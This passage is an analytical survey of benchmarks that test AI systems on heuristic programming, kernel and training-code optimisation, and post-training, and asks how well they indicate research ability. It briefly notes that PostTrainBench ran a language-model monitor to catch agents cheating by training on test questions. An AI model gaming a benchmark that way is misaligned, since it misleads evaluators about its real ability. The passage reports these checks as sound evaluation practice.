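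In May 2025 ALE-Agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 entrants in AHC047. It sped up its scoring calculation with a Poisson approximation and gave simulated annealing more kinds of changes to try, which helped it climb from 82nd place. Sakana AI reported that the agent sometimes could not fix its own bugs, kept polishing code that hardly affected the score, and struggled when finding a good algorithm required running experiments and observing the program's behaviour. The last weakness matters most here because such experimental work is the part of the contest closest to research.

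### How much comes from the model

Imajuku and colleagues measured the scaffold's contribution by adding its parts one at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. They used the ten lite problems, half of which come from short contests.

| Version of ALE-Agent | Short contests | Long contests | Overall | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program revised repeatedly | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $7.64 |
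| With advice and three turns per revision | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| With 30 parallel revisions and search | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The full agent scored 712 points more than the basic version with the same model, and 615 of those points came with the last step. Changing the model had a smaller effect. When the same researchers ran three models through a plain revision loop on these ten problems, the best (o4-mini-high) scored 395 points more than the worst (GPT-4.1 mini). A scaffold can also lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,198 in the plain loop but only 903 in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, which often quit early.

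Most of the gain therefore came from the scaffold and from test-time compute, the computation used while a model works on a problem. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Judging by the cost per response, the basic version used about 70 model responses per problem and the full agent nearly 900. The experiment didn't include a version that spent $100 on simple independent attempts, so much of the last improvement may come from the larger number of responses alone. Each version also ran only once, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. The 97 points from advice and extra turns could easily be noise, especially since the score on long contests fell. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming Agent Evaluation on ALE Bench*, a collection of published results, lists another agent, Leeroo, at 1,909 with the same model in January 2026. Its 30-point lead over ALE-Agent is too small to mean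 much.

ALE-Agent's dependence on many attempts is a serious limitation for AI research. It can make hundreds of attempts because each test takes ten seconds. If each test were a training run costing $1,000, then 900 tests would cost $900,000. The version with about 70 responses is a better guide to performance in that setting, and it scored below the human average.

### The win in AHC058

A later version of ALE-Agent won AHC058 in December 2025, against 804 people. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of production in a factory where some machines make apples and others build more machines. Sakana AI put the cost of the agent's four-hour run at about $1,300, including 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

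The winning program began with a greedy method, which always takes the option that looks best at the moment. Greedy methods undervalue upgrades whose benefits come later. Suppose an upgrade would raise a machine's output from one apple per step to two, but the machine won't start for another ten steps. A method that counts only the immediate gain values this upgrade at zero, even if the machine will then run for 100 steps and the upgrade would add 100 apples. ALE-Agent's program valued machines that were not yet running as if they already were, so it could choose such upgrades over ones with immediate benefits. Sakana AI calls this idea "virtual power".

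The program then improved its plan by simulated annealing, trying both small changes and large ones that rebuilt much of the plan with the greedy method. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata explained that the large changes mattered because the main decision was which series of machines to invest in, and small changes rarely switch a plan from one series to another. The problem's author, Hiroomi Nochide, had not anticipated this approach.

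Five months after an OpenAI system missed the winning idea in the 2025 final, an AI agent found a better approach than the one the problem's author had in mind. Iwata, a co-author of the ALE-Bench paper, said earlier versions had usually stayed within what authors expected. Sakana AI presented the result as proof that AI is capable of "original scientific discovery", but the evidence supports a more modest claim. Iwata said the human runner-up also used large changes to escape poor plans, and the general technique has a long history in operations research.

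Nochide's comments are more informative about research ability. He had expected language models to struggle with the problem because a good greedy method required insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he said that the agent never found this insight and that people were still better at the greedy part. The agent won by trying a vast number of promising variations and finding a clever form of annealing. It seems to have compensated for the weakness that Sakana AI listed after AHC047 without overcoming it.

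The win was the agent's best result in a series of contests, so its overall rating is a better summary of its record. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2,592, which would place the agent 66th among active AtCoder users. That is roughly the top 1%, if the number of active users is close to the 6,139 counted in 2025. The rating formula favours contestants with uneven results, so 66th place may overstate the agent's ability. But the rating also includes contests that the agent entered with older models, so it may understate the December version's ability.

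### Whether the score reflects more than general ability

Even if models with high ALE-Bench scores did better research, the cause might be general ability rather than a skill specific to heuristic programming and research. In that case, almost any demanding benchmark would predict research results about as well.

A correlation between ALE-Bench scores and research results can't settle this by itself. If general ability correlates at 0.9 with ALE-Bench scores and at 0.8 with research results, and nothing else connects them, the scores and the results will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Evidence of a special link would have to exceed that figure. Statisticians use the partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable:

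r(A,R | G) = (r(A,R) − r(A,G) × r(R,G)) / √((1 − r(A,G)²) × (1 − r(R,G)²))

A is the ALE-Bench score, R is research results and G is general ability. If A and R correlated at 0.85, their partial correlation controlling for G would be 0.13 / 0.26, or about 0.5, which would be good evidence of a link that general ability doesn't explain. If they correlated at 0.72, the partial correlation would be zero.

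Imajuku and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between average Performance on the full set of forty problems and on the lite set of ten, across 73 combinations of model, programming language and scaffold, but this doesn't bear on this question. A high figure was almost guaranteed, because the lite problems are part of the full set and they reused the same runs. The correlation shows that the lite set can stand in for the full set for comparing systems.

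Results from other programming contests show that high correlations arise easily. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the 2025 world finals of a university contest, and the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. Correlations between pairs of tests, calculated from their table, range from 0.89 to 0.93. General ability could produce these correlations, but so could training on contest problems, because all three tests require exact solutions to similar puzzles.

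A proper test would need ALE-Bench scores, a measure of general ability and research results for the same models. Epoch AI already publishes a general capability score for many models alongside its ALE-Bench data, but comparable research results are harder to get. If general ability alone explained the link between ALE-Bench scores and research results, the scores would still be some evidence of research ability, but there would be no special reason to prefer ALE-Bench to other hard tests. The scores would also be misleading whenever a developer raised them without raising general ability.

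### What contest training does to the scores

Ficek and colleagues mainly aimed to raise contest scores in this way. They collected 22,000 past contest problems, had a strong model write worked solutions, and trained two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on them. The smaller model uses 3 billion parameters at a time and the larger one uses 55 billion. They also trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning on contest problems.

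Contest training raised the smaller model's score at the 2025 olympiad, with one attempt per problem, from 130 to 291 out of 600, and its success rate on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 71.6%. Before any contest training, the larger model scored about 273 and 72.6% on the same tests. Someone who saw only these scores might think the two models about equally capable, but the smaller model's scores include a gain from contest training, which is the specialised bonus in the earlier calculation.

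Ficek and colleagues then prepared a version of the larger model for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The olympiad did not supervise the run or count it officially. The run kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it used up to 760 high-end processors. Five later runs with the team's standard method scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so most, but not all, would probably have beaten the top contestant.

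Specialised training explains less of this win than the smaller model's progress might suggest. On the 2025 problems, the first round of contest training added about 31 points to the larger model's single-attempt score. Repeated attempts, guided by official feedback on up to 50 submissions per problem, then raised the score from 304 to 502. As with ALE-Agent, most of the gain came from extra computation and quick, reliable feedback.

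The olympiad requires exact solutions, so these results don't show how far the same training would raise scores on heuristic problems. A developer could probably try it, since the ALE-Bench problems and their scorers are public. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming. Their contest-trained small model and the large model without that training have similar contest scores, so giving both the same research tasks would test directly whether those scores indicate research ability. Equal performance would suggest that contest training transfers to research, while a much better result from the large model would mean that the similar scores were misleading.

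## AlphaEvolve and tests of speeding up model training

ALE-Agent used its optimisation skill to plan an imaginary apple factory. When a similar search works on the programs that train AI models, the results directly measure how much that skill improves AI systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that Google has used on its own chips, data centres and training code. Other researchers have built tests in which an AI system must speed up a small training program.

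### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves a program by revising it many times and keeping the best versions. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple first program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with the system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically also supplies the scorer.

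AlphaEvolve stores the programs it has tried in a database. It samples some of the better ones, puts them in a prompt, and has a language model propose changes. It then runs the changed programs, scores them, adds them to the database, and repeats the cycle. Google used two of its Gemini models to propose changes, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one to supply better suggestions.

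One of Google's uses of AlphaEvolve was to speed up matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training a language model. A chip performs it by running a kernel, a small program for a single operation. Large matrices don't fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into blocks. Larger blocks need fewer transfers from slower memory, but blocks that are too large don't fit. The best block size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. A program that chooses the blocks can be scored much like a contest entry, by how fast the multiplication runs.

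The loop closely resembles ALE-Agent's and also needs many graded attempts. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noted in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind, generated millions. He called this improvement remarkable. Needing fewer samples makes such a search more practical when each attempt takes a lot of compute.

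### What Google gained

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices that an important Gemini kernel multiplies. This sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for another central operation in language models, by up to 32.5%. Google says that tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

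AlphaEvolve also improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. For example, a machine might have 32 processors and 128 GB of memory, with current jobs that use all the memory but only 20 processors. The other 12 sit idle because any new job would need memory too. A better rule for combining jobs leaves fewer processors idle. Google says AlphaEvolve's rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

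Assigning computing jobs is much like a heuristic contest problem, but doing it better helps AI research only indirectly, because Google's AI researchers share the recovered computing power with the company's other services.

### What a local speed-up does for the whole

Speeding up the kernel by 23% cut total training time by only 1% because the kernel was a small part of training. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, its running time falls by 18.7% (1 − 1/1.23). For that to save 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of training time (0.01 / 0.187), which is also the most that any kernel speedup could have saved.

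By Amdahl's law, if a component takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. The table shows how much of the total time different speed-ups save.

| Component's share of total time | Component 1.23 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 24.5% |
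| 90% | 16.8% | 45.0% | 88.3% |

Making a component 52 times as fast saves about as much time as a 23% speed-up of a component that takes five times as long. A large local gain is a poor guide to the overall gain unless the component's share of the total time is known. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's kernel-writing agent sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times. For a component that takes 5% of the total time, speed-ups of that size would save between 1.7% and 2.5% of the total.

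*AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that uses Amdahl's law to decide which kernel to work on. It moves to the next kernel once it has doubled the current one's speed, spent two hours on it, made five failed changes in a row, or reached 90% of the chip's peak performance. Stopping at double speed makes sense because doubling already saves half the time that work on the kernel could save. These are simple rules for deciding where to spend effort, but the developers wrote them, so their success is not evidence that the model has research taste.

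A 1% saving is still worth $1 million on a $100 million training run, and later runs that use the same kernel benefit too. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, so a large acceleration would need many such discoveries or much larger ones.

### Later results and the human share of the work

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported many further uses. Google's chip designers now use the system regularly, and in two days it found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether more savings followed the first 1%. Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers, and according to an update to their post, the system became generally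 available in July 2026.

Google says one customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks while improving its quality. Doubling the speed halves the training time, a proportional saving about 50 times the one Google reported for Gemini. AlphaEvolve may have improved in the intervening year, but the starting code probably explains much of the difference. Google employs specialists to tune Gemini's training, so there was less waste to remove.

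All these figures come from Google, which sells the system. Davis found the 2025 infrastructure gains impressive but said Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. He asked how much human time and computing power the results had taken and how many attempts had failed. He also pointed out that users can adjust many of AlphaEvolve's settings, and that finding good ones may take a lot of experience.

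The human time matters because designing the scorer is a part of research that programming tests leave out. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Both can be true, since someone can start a first run quickly and then spend months learning what to reward. If that is typical, AlphaEvolve's results reflect its users' research ability as well as its own optimisation skill.

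### One method for contests and kernels

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies a single method, TTT-Discover, to both AtCoder problems and GPU kernels, which makes the paper the most direct link between the two skills. AlphaEvolve and ALE-Agent improve only the prompts they give a model, while TTT-Discover also trains the model on its own attempts at the one problem it is working on.

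It starts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 programs, most of them revisions of promising earlier ones, and then trains on their scores by reinforcement learning. A full run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, but here a single excellent program is enough. Suppose one approach always gets a reward of 1, while another gets 2 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise. The averages are 1 and 0.65, so ordinary training favours the safe approach. TTT-Discover instead maximises log E[exp(βR)], where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how heavily the best results count. With β at 5, the safe approach scores 5 and the risky one about 7.7, so training favours the risky one.

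The table compares the results with those of the best human entrants and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, as many as TTT-Discover makes in a full run. TriMul is an operation in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. MLA-Decode is part of how DeepSeek's language models produce text.

| Task | Best human | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC039, points | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
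| AHC058, points | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode on an MI300X chip, microseconds | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

Both contest programs would have won, though by less than 0.1%. The AHC039 run also started from a program by ALE-Agent that would already have placed fifth. The TriMul kernel took 15% less time than the best human-written kernel. On MLA-Decode the method did no better than the leading human entrants, but it had to develop its kernel on a different chip from the one used in the competition.

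The ALE-Agent experiments left open whether the gains from search come simply from making more attempts. For TriMul, they clearly did not. In a separate set of runs on that kernel, independent attempts reached 5,352 microseconds, revising earlier programs without training the model reached 2,061, and the full method reached 1,203. Training without revision hardly helped, at 5,274. On other problems, however, making more attempts can help a lot. On a number theory problem, independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's published result.

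The organisers of the kernel competition reviewed the TriMul solution and said it used a similar strategy to the best human solutions but executed it better, mainly by merging more steps so that the chip moved less data. So a kernel, like a contest entry, can beat every human entry by refining a known idea. The organisers also warned that the kernel stores some numbers at low precision. The competition allowed this, and it improved the kernel's score, but it might make the calculation unstable in full workloads, so a company might have to undo it.

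The common method shows that the same kind of search can work on both contest problems and kernels. It doesn't show that a model good at one will be good at the other, because TTT-Discover trained the model separately for each kind of task and never tested whether practice on AtCoder problems improved its kernels. A direct test would train a model on many heuristic contests and then give it unfamiliar kernels, or compare contest and kernel scores across many models. The method also needs a score that rises gradually with the quality of the solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems without such a score to future work, and many research questions lack one.

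### Reproducing faster training

A faster kernel barely changes how a model learns. AI researchers also look for better ways to train models, and the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, covers both kinds of improvement. Participants train a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 3.

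Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each task an AI agent receives the training program behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next record. Its score is the fraction of the human improvement it recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it to 9.5, the agent scores 0.5 / 2, or 25%. The agent may also get hints about what people changed, as pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal language), a description in words, or a short paper.

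Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three kinds of hint in its best scaffold. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. Thus, even when hints described the idea, the models often failed to turn it into a working experiment.

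Each attempt could take up to an hour, and a run could last at most 20 hours, so agents had far fewer attempts than ALE-Agent. These conditions are closer to those of a researcher whose experiments are slow. With a single kind of hint, independent attempts usually worked as well as the more elaborate searches. Twenty attempts may be too few for a search to build on its earlier results.

Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own programs instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Research usually builds on earlier work, so good scores on separate tasks can overstate what an agent could achieve over a long project.

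The study's four models are all from early 2025, so its results are now poor evidence of what AI systems can do. Newer models would probably score much higher, though some of the gain could come from memorising the records and their code, which are public. A high score with hints would show that a system can reproduce research, an ability that Zhao and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for a research agent.

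### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a tool that lets an agent look for improvements to a small training program. The agent changes the code, trains a model for a fixed time (usually five minutes), checks the loss, and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 overnight. The website Garry's List reports that a larger version on eight H100 chips ran 276 experiments and kept 29 changes.

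Some of the 29 changes the agent kept may not have been real improvements. The loss varies a little between runs, so a useless change sometimes appears to help. If none of the 276 changes had any effect and the agent kept every result that beat its previous best, it would keep about five by chance. The agent almost certainly found some real improvements, but the number of changes it kept is a poor measure of how many, especially because each real improvement sets a new baseline that later useless changes can beat by chance.

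The short training time can also favour changes that would do worse in a longer run. A small model can process more text in five minutes than a large one, so it may have the lower loss then even if the large model would be far better after a day. Similarly, a setting that makes a model learn quickly at first may slow its progress later.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy expects AI companies to address this by having groups of agents tune small models and then try the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. He acknowledged that this is much more complex with a frontier model, whose training code is vastly larger than his 630 lines, but called the rest "just engineering". His proposal is a sensible way to filter out false gains. However, each larger test costs more, so the agents get cheap feedback only in the early stages, and someone still has to choose which ideas to test at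 larger scales.

### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest reported speed-ups come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

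This is strong evidence of improvement because the models worked on the same task. If the test had used different code each year, later speed-ups might have been larger only because the later code contained more waste. The comparison with people is less complete, because it gives the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up but not how fast the code would be after a month of human work. Speed-ups multiply, so a 52-fold speed-up is equivalent to nearly three successive fourfold ones. The second and third would probably be much harder than the first, and a person might take weeks to find them or never find them.

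Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that readers shouldn't take it as a speed-up of real training. By Amdahl's law, the whole program could become 52 times as fast only if the parts the model could not speed up took less than 1/52, or 1.9%, of the original time. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, improved a kernel that took about 5% of Gemini's training time, which left about 95% untouched. A company's main training code is unlikely to be inefficient enough for a 52-fold speed-up of the whole program.

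The rise from 3 to 52 is therefore good evidence that Claude became much better at optimising code, but it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic can develop the next Claude. The task also doesn't test the ability to choose what to study, because Anthropic sets the goal and the measure in advance. Anthropic says models are still much worse than people at making that choice.

### Which gains carry over to larger models

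Whether a gain carries over depends partly on what the system changed. A kernel that does the same calculation in less time also speeds up a larger model, as long as that model uses the operation on matrices of similar shape. Some gains also carry over to other hardware. TTT-Discover timed its TriMul kernels only on H100 chips during training, but its best kernel was also faster than every human entry on three other types of chip, and about twice as fast on one of them.

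Changes to how a model learns are less predictable, because the best settings for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a method for updating a model's internal values during training, and Zhao and colleagues cite later work in which it also helped much larger models. But Anthropic reports that a method its agents developed in a safety experiment did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Muon is the better example of research that improves AI systems, but people invented it, and the reported results from autoresearch and Anthropic's training-code task don't include a comparable discovery by an AI system.

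Many other gains come from removing waste, and the same waste can be removed only once. One speedrun record came entirely from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library, and Zhao and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. If AI systems mainly remove existing waste, progress will be fast at first and slow down as the code improves. To keep accelerating research, they would have to keep finding new methods or tuning new models and chips as these appear. Google's regular use of AlphaEvolve in chip design suggests that such tuning work recurs.

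AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is still the best-documented gain on a frontier model. Google measured it on Gemini itself, so there is no doubt that it transfers, but outsiders cannot check it or Anthropic's figures. The TriMul results are easier to trust because the competition's organisers verified them, and anyone with the hardware can rerun autoresearch, but neither shows how much time a company would save on a frontier model. A company could find out by giving an older and a newer model the same production training code and comparing how much each reduces total training time. If the model that scores 52 on Anthropic's small task saved barely more time than the one that scores 3, the score would mostly reflect how inefficient the test program was.

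## RE-Bench and PostTrainBench

Besides making training programs faster, AI researchers collect training data, choose training methods, repair other people's programs and work out why a result got worse. Since late 2024, several groups have built benchmarks from jobs like these. The tasks look far more like AI research than moving robots on a grid does, so they should be a better proxy for research ability if resemblance matters. But they still have a fixed scorer, and most give the agent working code to start from.

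### RE-Bench and the two-hour crossover

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as writing fast GPU kernels and speeding up training across several chips. METR gave AI agents and human experts up to eight hours per attempt and scored their solutions on a continuous scale, to distinguish mediocre solutions from excellent ones.

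The agents led when both sides had two hours but fell behind the people when they had longer. According to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, an index entry on the benchmark, the leading models of late 2024 levelled off after about two hours while the experts kept improving. As a hypothetical example, if an agent achieves 60% of the possible improvement in two hours and then stalls, while a person achieves 30% in two hours and 90% in eight, the agent wins a two-hour test but loses an eight-hour one. This pattern is plausible because an agent reads unfamiliar code in minutes, while a person may need an hour or more to understand it and then benefits from that understanding for the rest of the day.

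METR later included RE-Bench tasks in the larger suite it uses to measure time horizons, and some forecasters used RE-Bench as a starting point for their forecasts. The crossover was found in models that are now about two years old, and newer models can improve their work for many hours on similar tasks. It's hard to say where the crossover lies today, because the newer benchmarks described below compare agents with finished human work, not with people working under the same time limit.

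### Post-training a small model

Training on a lot of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but often fails to answer a question in a usable form. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by training it on good answers and then by reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can post-train a model on their own.

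Each agent received one of four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters), a test on which to raise the model's score, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 chip. Rank and colleagues supplied no training data, starter code or suggested method. The rules prohibited training on the test questions and submitting a different model. A language model checked each run for cheating, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

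In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at programming. It downloaded a dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and started training on 203,178 examples. At that speed, training would have taken nearly 15 hours, and the command timed out after almost six. With about four hours left, the agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7% on the test. A final attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%, up from zero. The agent recovered sensibly, but an experienced researcher would have estimated the running time first and had most of the day left for experiments. A contest in which each trial takes seconds would hardly have penalised this mistake.

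Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average over all four base models and seven tests, at 23.2%. Scores had risen quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The developers' official post-trained versions of the same small models averaged 51.1%.

The base models averaged 7.5%, but this figure makes the agents' gains look larger than they were. Base models often fail because they put answers in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples in the prompt, without the usual chat format, raises their scores substantially and requires no training.

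| Test | Base model | Base model with examples | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
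| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent's whole lead over the base models prompted with examples comes from function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to another program. Without that test, and with the relative weights of the others unchanged, the agent's models average 18.9% and the base models with examples 19.4%. So on most of what PostTrainBench measures, ten hours of work by the best agent helped about as much as putting examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expected something like this. They thought agents could reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format answers, and that going much further would require reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or new methods.

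Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. This is impressive because the agent had one GPU for ten hours, while official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours. But Google's version also had to chat, reason and write in many languages, whereas the agent could let every other ability decline.

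### Newer scores and specialised models

More recent models have come much closer to the official versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version on function calling and came within three points of it on science questions and health advice, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, against 49.2%. These averages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which covered all four base models, but GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version, while Opus 4.6 had closed 36% over all four. Format alone probably can't explain that much progress.

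Developers can also train for this benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent's work more structure, and proposes training models on many similar tasks. As with contests, such training would make a high score weaker evidence of wider ability.

PostTrainBench also offers a small test of whether coding skill carries over to research work. GPT-5.2 averaged 21.4%, while GPT-5.2 Codex, a version that OpenAI specialised for coding, averaged 17.2%. Specialising in coding didn't help here and may have hurt. However, each model had only three runs, and the difference may come from habits more than skill, since GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three hours. The comparison is still a useful test of the proxy because the two models are about the same age.

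### How agents use a long time limit

Many agents on PostTrainBench left most of their ten hours unused. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after 53 minutes on average at its medium reasoning setting. When Rank and colleagues raised the limit to 20 hours, agents often stopped well before the tenth hour. Claude Opus 4.5 kept checking the remaining time, but its results levelled off after about five hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the limit.

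*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. Researchers and engineers contributed 36 tasks based on problems from their own jobs. Fifteen concern system software, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve developing models, and four require fast GPU code. The agent starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Scores are scaled against a human-written reference solution, which the agent never sees.

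For tasks about speed, the score is

½ × log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / reference time),

with a maximum of 1. In one task the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds. The logarithm of 750/18 is 3.73 and that of 750/100 is 2.01, so the score is ½ × 3.73 / 2.01, or about 0.93. Matching the reference would have earned 0.5. Each halving of the time adds about 0.17 on this task, so an agent gets as much credit for going from 40 to 20 milliseconds as for going from 400 to 200.

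Claude Opus 4.6 took 44 rounds of changes and measurements, about 40 minutes in all, to get there. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and quit. Across all tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50, and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36. Xu and colleagues read all 302 runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models. They found that GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and some others kept working or thinking until time ran out without submitting anything. In 9 of its 12 runs on GPU tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took fewer than ten actions before the deadline.

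Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. In their data, models that took more steps generally scored higher, but this may be because models continue when they keep finding improvements. They also tried a scaffold that told agents to keep optimising and not to submit early. On 25 of the tasks, it raised the average score of MiMo-V2.5 by 0.20 and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 0.13, but GPT-5.4's fell by 0.03, even though early stopping had seemed the clearest explanation for its low score. GPT-5.4 did best in a lightweight scaffold in which the other three models did badly.

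Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, give another reason to doubt that persistence matters most. They ran seven newer models three times on each AutoLab task, for 756 runs in total. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar average scores, 0.663 and 0.652, but Gemini's first measured version already scored 84% of its eventual best, and Gemini averaged only 2.5 measured rounds per run. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its best score and averaged ten rounds. A strong first attempt with few revisions can therefore score about as well as a weaker one with many, at least on tasks of this length.

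Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.50 in Xu and colleagues' earlier study of the same tasks. Li and colleagues used a different scaffold, Claude Code, and told the agent to keep an experiment journal, which probably explains most of the difference. Comparing GPT-5.4's 0.36 in the older study with GPT-5.5's 0.663 in the newer one would overstate how much the model itself had improved.

Even an agent that stays active may not benefit from a longer session. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that several short sessions can beat one long session using the same total number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). In a long session, the agent uses up tokens rereading its growing history, and that history can make it behave worse. In one kernel task, agents repeatedly declared their programs optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue.

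*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) found a more mixed pattern when it split 24 hours of work per task into either four six-hour runs or two twelve-hour runs. GPT-5, with a scaffold that searches over many solutions, improved on the published result in 33.9% of the six-hour runs and 49.0% of the twelve-hour runs. But the four shorter runs produced at least one success on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 56.2% for the two longer runs. Someone who wants one good result from each project might prefer the shorter runs, provided that a scorer can pick out the best one. A researcher who needs each result before planning the next experiment has more use for the reliability of longer runs.

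### Routine tuning

An agent can work for 12 hours and still explore very little. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave four agents the published code for 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks in fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 chips to improve the best published model.

At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.8%, and GPT-5.4 in Codex by 4.4%. Opus's median improvement was 5.6%, and two benchmarks account for more than half of its average.

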